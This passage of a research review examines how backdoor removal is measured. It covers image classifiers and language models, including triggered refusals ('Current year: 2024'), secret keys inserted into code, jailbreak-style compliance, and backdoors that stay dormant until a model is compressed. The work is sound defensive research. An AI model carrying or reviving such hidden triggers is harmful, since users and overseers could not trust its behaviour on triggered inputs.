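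Testing many variations of a trigger does not rule out an effect from untested ones. Weber and colleagues' mathematical guarantee covers every sufficiently small trigger, but it held for only about a quarter of the images in their CIFAR-10 test.

Internal comparisons like BEC are a reasonable start for testing the claim about the weights, provided that the clean network is a fair reference. The control in *TARE* would be a useful reference if it received the same repair, because it would then share the backdoored network's original training recipe and any changes that the repair makes to networks in general. Matching individual neurons would still be a problem, since Xu and colleagues warn that using the same random seed doesn't make the two trained networks identical.

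Min and colleagues use another internal test that avoids matching neurons between separately trained networks. They average the weights of the backdoored and repaired networks in different proportions and measure ASR for each mixture. With the usual repairs, ASR rose above 20% as the backdoored network's share increased past one half. After repair with the real trigger, ASR stayed at 2% or below over the same range and remained low until the backdoored network's share exceeded 80%. This suggests that the usual repairs stop soon after ASR becomes low, when the repaired weights are still fairly close to the backdoored ones.

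Retesting after further training gives more direct evidence. Min and colleagues briefly trained repaired networks on data that included a few triggered images with the attacker's label. Networks repaired with ANP and FST regained average ASRs of roughly 82% and 85%. Clean networks given the same training did not reach similar ASRs, which suggests that the repaired networks had retained something from the original attack rather than learning a new backdoor.

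The repair with the real trigger passed this test too. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, its average ASR over four attacks rose from 1.3% to 2.2% after the extra training. A user can't carry out that repair, but Min and colleagues also proposed path-aware minimisation (PAM), which uses only estimated triggers and pushes the weights further from the backdoored network. In the same setting, PAM's ASR rose from 2.2% to 4.6%.

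These results are encouraging for PAM, but they don't show whether the model still predicted the correct labels after the extra training, because Min and colleagues measured only ASR and clean accuracy. Measuring SIA before and after that training would show this.

*Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes backdoors that usually stay dormant in the original model and become active when it is compressed by pruning or by quantisation, which stores the weights with less numerical precision. The original model could therefore have a low ASR and a high SIA even though no one has repaired it. If people will use the compressed model, researchers should measure both again on that version.

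## The same question for language models

Measuring source-instance accuracy (SIA) requires a true label for every triggered input. Text classification datasets have such labels, as image classification datasets do. A chatbot writes free text, and many replies to a prompt can be equally good, so researchers first have to decide what counts as a restored answer.

### Text classifiers

In text classification, the input might be a film review or a news story, and the trigger might be a rare word, a phrase or a style of writing. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports SIA for such classifiers under the name "poisoned accuracy".

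Their defence, FRS, is related to the randomised smoothing that Weber and colleagues used. It makes 20 copies of the model and adds random noise to their weights. It searches the input for passages that strongly affect the prediction, alters them more often than the rest, and combines the copies' predictions by vote. The attacker had planted the backdoor in BERT, a widely used language model, before the user trained the model for a particular task.

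The most useful results come from AG's News, a set of news stories in four topics, because SIA adds nothing to attack success rate (ASR) when there are only two classes. These are the results for five defences against BadPre, an attack that needs no data from the user's task:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 83.8% | 71.3% | 42.6% |
| Bite | 91.3% | 76.4% | 42.6% |
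| PSIM | 90.9% | 74.9% | 42.0% |
| TextGuard | 85.8% | 83.8% | 41.0% |
| FRS | 92.3% | 89.3% | 36.9% |

TextGuard classifies triggered texts more accurately than PSIM, although a comparison of only ASR and clean accuracy would favor PSIM. The two have almost the same ASR, and PSIM is five points more accurate on clean texts, but the trigger lowers PSIM's accuracy by 16 points and TextGuard's by only two.

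The last two columns add up to more than 100% in every row, so the other-class rate can't be calculated from these figures. If He and colleagues included texts from the target class, the sum could reach 125% with four equally common classes, but for FRS it is 126.3%. Something else must also differ, perhaps the mix of classes or the texts used for each measure.

Reporting poisoned accuracy is not standard for text either. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) also tests a defence on AG News, but its metrics are clean accuracy and ASR.

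### What counts as a restored answer

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, give a definition that works for free text. The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent. If x is the prompt and T(x) is the prompt with the trigger added, the goal is

p_repaired(answer | T(x)) ≈ p_backdoored(answer | x).

Each side of the comparison is a probability distribution over possible answers. The backdoored model behaves more or less normally when the trigger is absent, so its answers to the plain prompt can serve as the reference in place of the true label.

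Requiring both answers to use the same words would be too strict, since a model can answer one prompt well in several ways. A more practical test is to grade the answers to both versions of each prompt and compare how often each version gets a good answer. This test is weaker than the definition, because two sets of answers can be equally good and still differ in content or style.

A language model's response to a triggered prompt can still be the attacker's output, a restored answer, or something else, but it is harder to decide what counts as the attacker's output. An image classifier either outputs the label "truck" or doesn't, whereas a language model trained to give one particular refusal can produce dozens of slightly different refusals. ASR depends on how many of these the researcher counts as successes.

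The right answer also depends on the prompt. Some backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. For these, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) defines ASR as the share of triggered harmful prompts that the model does not refuse. A low ASR then means the model usually refuses these prompts, as it should, but refusing a harmless request, such as one for a recipe, would be a failure.

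### Removing a backdoor that causes refusals

A re-evaluation published in 2026 examined this last kind of failure. It repeated experiments from *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) on two chatbots with about seven billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The backdoor made the models refuse in the same words whenever a request began with "Current year: 2024".

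Yu and colleagues looked for the backdoor in the models' attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. They took prompts without the trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output on triggered prompts, and measured how much more probable the backdoored answer became. They treated the 32 heads with the largest effects, about 3% of the total, as candidates for carrying the backdoor.

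They tried two ways of removing it. The first, ablation, sets those heads' outputs to zero. The second adds up the 32 heads' average outputs on triggered prompts to get a "backdoor vector", then subtracts this vector from the model's activations at one layer and the last position in the prompt.

Ablating all 32 heads did little against the refusal backdoor, leaving ASR at 69.5% on Llama and 90.6% on Qwen. Subtracting the vector at each model's best layer seemed to work much better, reducing ASR from 100% to 4.7% on Llama and 25.0% on Qwen.

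The re-evaluation got broadly similar ASRs with the same methods. It used 256 test prompts that had played no part in planting the backdoor, and it also sorted the models' answers into four grades:

- *Good*: appropriate and accurate.
- *Strange*: appropriate, but with irrelevant material or small typing errors.
- *Wrong*: false, off the question, or in breach of an instruction.
- *Refused*: an explicit refusal or an invented excuse.

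Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers. The re-evaluation's author checked its grading by hand on 280 answers, and the two agreed on 256 (91.4%). After reviewing the 24 disagreements, the author judged that the model was wrong on 13 and the hand grade was wrong on 11, which gives accuracies of 95.4% for the model and 96.1% for the hand grades. These figures are slightly high because they assume that every grade the two agreed on was right.

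Grading showed that many apparent successes were reworded refusals. With 32 heads ablated, Llama's ASR on the new prompts was 65.2%, but the model refused about 99% of them. In 58 of the 256 answers, it only changed "I am sorry" to some version of "We are sorry", which ASR counted as a successful removal.

The same thing happened with the backdoor vector. At layer 20, where Llama's ASR was lowest, 69.5% of its answers were exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that."

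### Behavioural attack success rate

The re-evaluation summarises the grades in a behavioural attack success rate (BASR):

BASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal ÷ share of good answers expected).

The first share is for triggered prompts, and the expected share is what the model achieves when the trigger has no influence. Dividing by the expected share matters because these models don't always answer well even without a trigger.

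For Llama, 65.63% of answers should have been good, which is 168 out of 256. After subtraction of the vector at the best layer, 30.47% were good, or 78 out of 256. BASR was therefore

1 − 78 ÷ 168 = 1 − 0.464 = 0.536.

Before removal, BASR was 100%, so the vector reduced it by about 46 points. The results for both models were:

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in ASR, from the original paper | 95 points | 75 points |
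| Good answers expected | 65.6% | 73.8% |
| Good answers to triggered prompts after removal | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| BASR before removal | 100% | 99.5% |
| BASR after removal | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Reduction in BASR | 46 points | 28 points |

BASR is a close relative of SIA. If a good answer counts as a correct label, the share of good answers to triggered prompts is SIA, and the expected share is accuracy without the trigger. Then

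BASR = 1 − SIA ÷ baseline accuracy.

This is the same formula as the recovery difference ratio (RDR) that Dunnett and colleagues use for image classifiers. A BASR of 53.6% means the model still fails to give more than half of the good answers it should have given.

A clean-model baseline would come from a model that never had a backdoor, and this one does not. Planting the backdoor also made Qwen's ordinary answers worse, because the training examples were poor. The repair would probably look even less successful if it were measured against the original Qwen.

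The choice of metric also affected the repair. Layer 20 was the best choice for Llama by ASR, but layer 11 gave the most good answers, about ten times as many as layer 20, and fewer than half as many refusals. The 46-point reduction comes from layer 11. At layer 20, only about 3% of answers can have been good, so BASR would have been around 95%, even though ASR was below 5%. Tuning the method by ASR would have produced a model that was still almost useless on triggered prompts.

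### How far to trust the re-evaluation

Neither sampling error nor grading errors can explain the gap between 95 and 46 points. With 256 prompts, the reduction in BASR for Llama could plausibly be between about 38 and 57 points, if the two shares of good answers are treated as independent. If the grader was wrong about 4.6% of the answers, and every error turned a good answer into a bad one, the reduction would rise to about 54 points. The best layer was chosen using the same test prompts, which also slightly favours the repair.

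It is less clear how much of the remaining BASR comes from the backdoor. Despite its name, BASR counts every missing good answer, including those lost because the repair damaged the model. Subtracting the backdoor vector could well cause such damage. The vector is a sum of activations on triggered prompts, so subtracting it also removes what those heads normally contribute. In image networks, Ahlers and colleagues instead subtracted the difference between triggered and clean activations.

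Grading answers to prompts without the trigger would help separate the two causes, much as clean accuracy does for a classifier. The re-evaluation did this for ablation and found damage in both models. Qwen's answers to these prompts began to get worse after two heads were ablated, before ablation had much effect on the backdoor, and Qwen started refusing harmless requests. The results for the vector cover only triggered prompts. Llama's many short apologies at layer 20 look like remnants of the backdoor, but its wrong answers could have either cause.

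The wider conclusions rest on one person's work with two small models and one kind of backdoor. A fixed refusal may also be an unusually hard case for ASR. Chatbots can already refuse in many ways, so a small change that makes one wording less likely can easily produce another. A backdoor that inserts a particular password into computer code has fewer near-equivalent outputs. The same test on other backdoors might show a smaller gap between ASR and answer quality.

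Even so, the result casts doubt on the original claim about this backdoor. The paper by Yu and colleagues has since appeared in the programme of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. Its abstract still says that the vector can "completely neutralize" a backdoor, citing an ASR close to zero as evidence.

### Other recent repairs

Newer papers use better versions of ASR, but these versions still don't test recovery. Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, assumes that the defender already knows the trigger. It finds the direction in which the trigger shifts the model's activations and edits the weights so that the edited layers no longer write in that direction. The edit is designed to preserve other directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests.

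Kim and colleagues tested it on six backdoors in each of two models with about four billion parameters. Average ASR fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen. For the refusal backdoors, they counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of several phrases, including "sorry", "as an AI" and "will not". This list would catch both of the reworded apologies described above, but it would miss "I can't assist with that request" and wrongly count a good answer that included "will not". Such false matches seem to be rare, because at most 1.5% of the repaired models' answers to untriggered prompts matched the list.

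Refusal was the hardest behaviour for NEEDLE to remove, with an ASR of up to 15.5% on Qwen. The other answers to triggered prompts contained none of the listed phrases, but that doesn't show they were good. Kim and colleagues measured general ability on standard tests without the trigger, where the average drop was below 1%. As with ASR and clean accuracy for images, neither result measures how well the model answers when the trigger is present.

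They also compared the word probabilities of the backdoored and repaired models on 200 triggered prompts. If they used the procedure they describe for clean prompts, the reference was the backdoored model's behaviour with the trigger present. A large difference would show that the behaviour had changed, but not that it had returned to normal. To test their own definition, they would have to compare the repaired model on the triggered prompt with the backdoored model on the same prompt without the trigger.

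Another recent method uses this comparison for training. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that fill in many words of an answer at once instead of writing them in order. Its method, UNMASK, first identifies the trigger, then trains a copy of the backdoored model on 512 ordinary prompts. The copy receives each prompt with the trigger and learns to match the original model's predictions for the same prompt without it. The training also keeps the copy's predictions on prompts without the trigger close to the original's.

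UNMASK therefore rewards recovery directly, as Dunnett and colleagues' invertible pruning masks do for images. It cut average ASR from 95% to 1%. A language model judged whether each answer showed the attacker's behaviour, which is more flexible than searching for fixed phrases. The same judge rated answer quality from 1 to 5, and the average hardly changed, from 3.57 to 3.56. But these ratings covered only answers to clean prompts. The training gives good reason to expect that answers to triggered prompts recovered too, although it matches only the model's first predictions, before it has generated any of the answer. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by rating the answers they had already generated to measure ASR.

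Training on the right answers doesn't guarantee recovery on every kind of prompt. Kim and colleagues tested a simpler method that adds the known trigger to 100 general prompts and trains the model to give the ordinary answers. It cut the ASR of one refusal backdoor on Qwen to 0.5%, but left the ASR of backdoors that inserted a secret key into code between 84% and 91.5% across the two models. Those backdoors were meant to act only on requests for code, so the general prompts probably gave the training little to correct. Grading answers to triggered prompts would also miss such a backdoor if the test prompts didn't include the kind of request that activates it.

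Two other papers on removing unknown backdoors also rely on ASR. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) combines it with clean accuracy and a utility score, while *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) combines it with changes in the model's activations.

Code would be a good place to start measuring recovery because it doesn't require a language model as judge. Kim and colleagues already used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming tasks with automatic tests, to check whether their repaired models could still write working programs. Running the same tasks with the trigger added to each prompt would give a pass rate comparable to SIA. Dividing that rate by the pass rate without the trigger would show how much of the model's normal ability had returned, and a separate search for the secret key would show whether the attack still worked.
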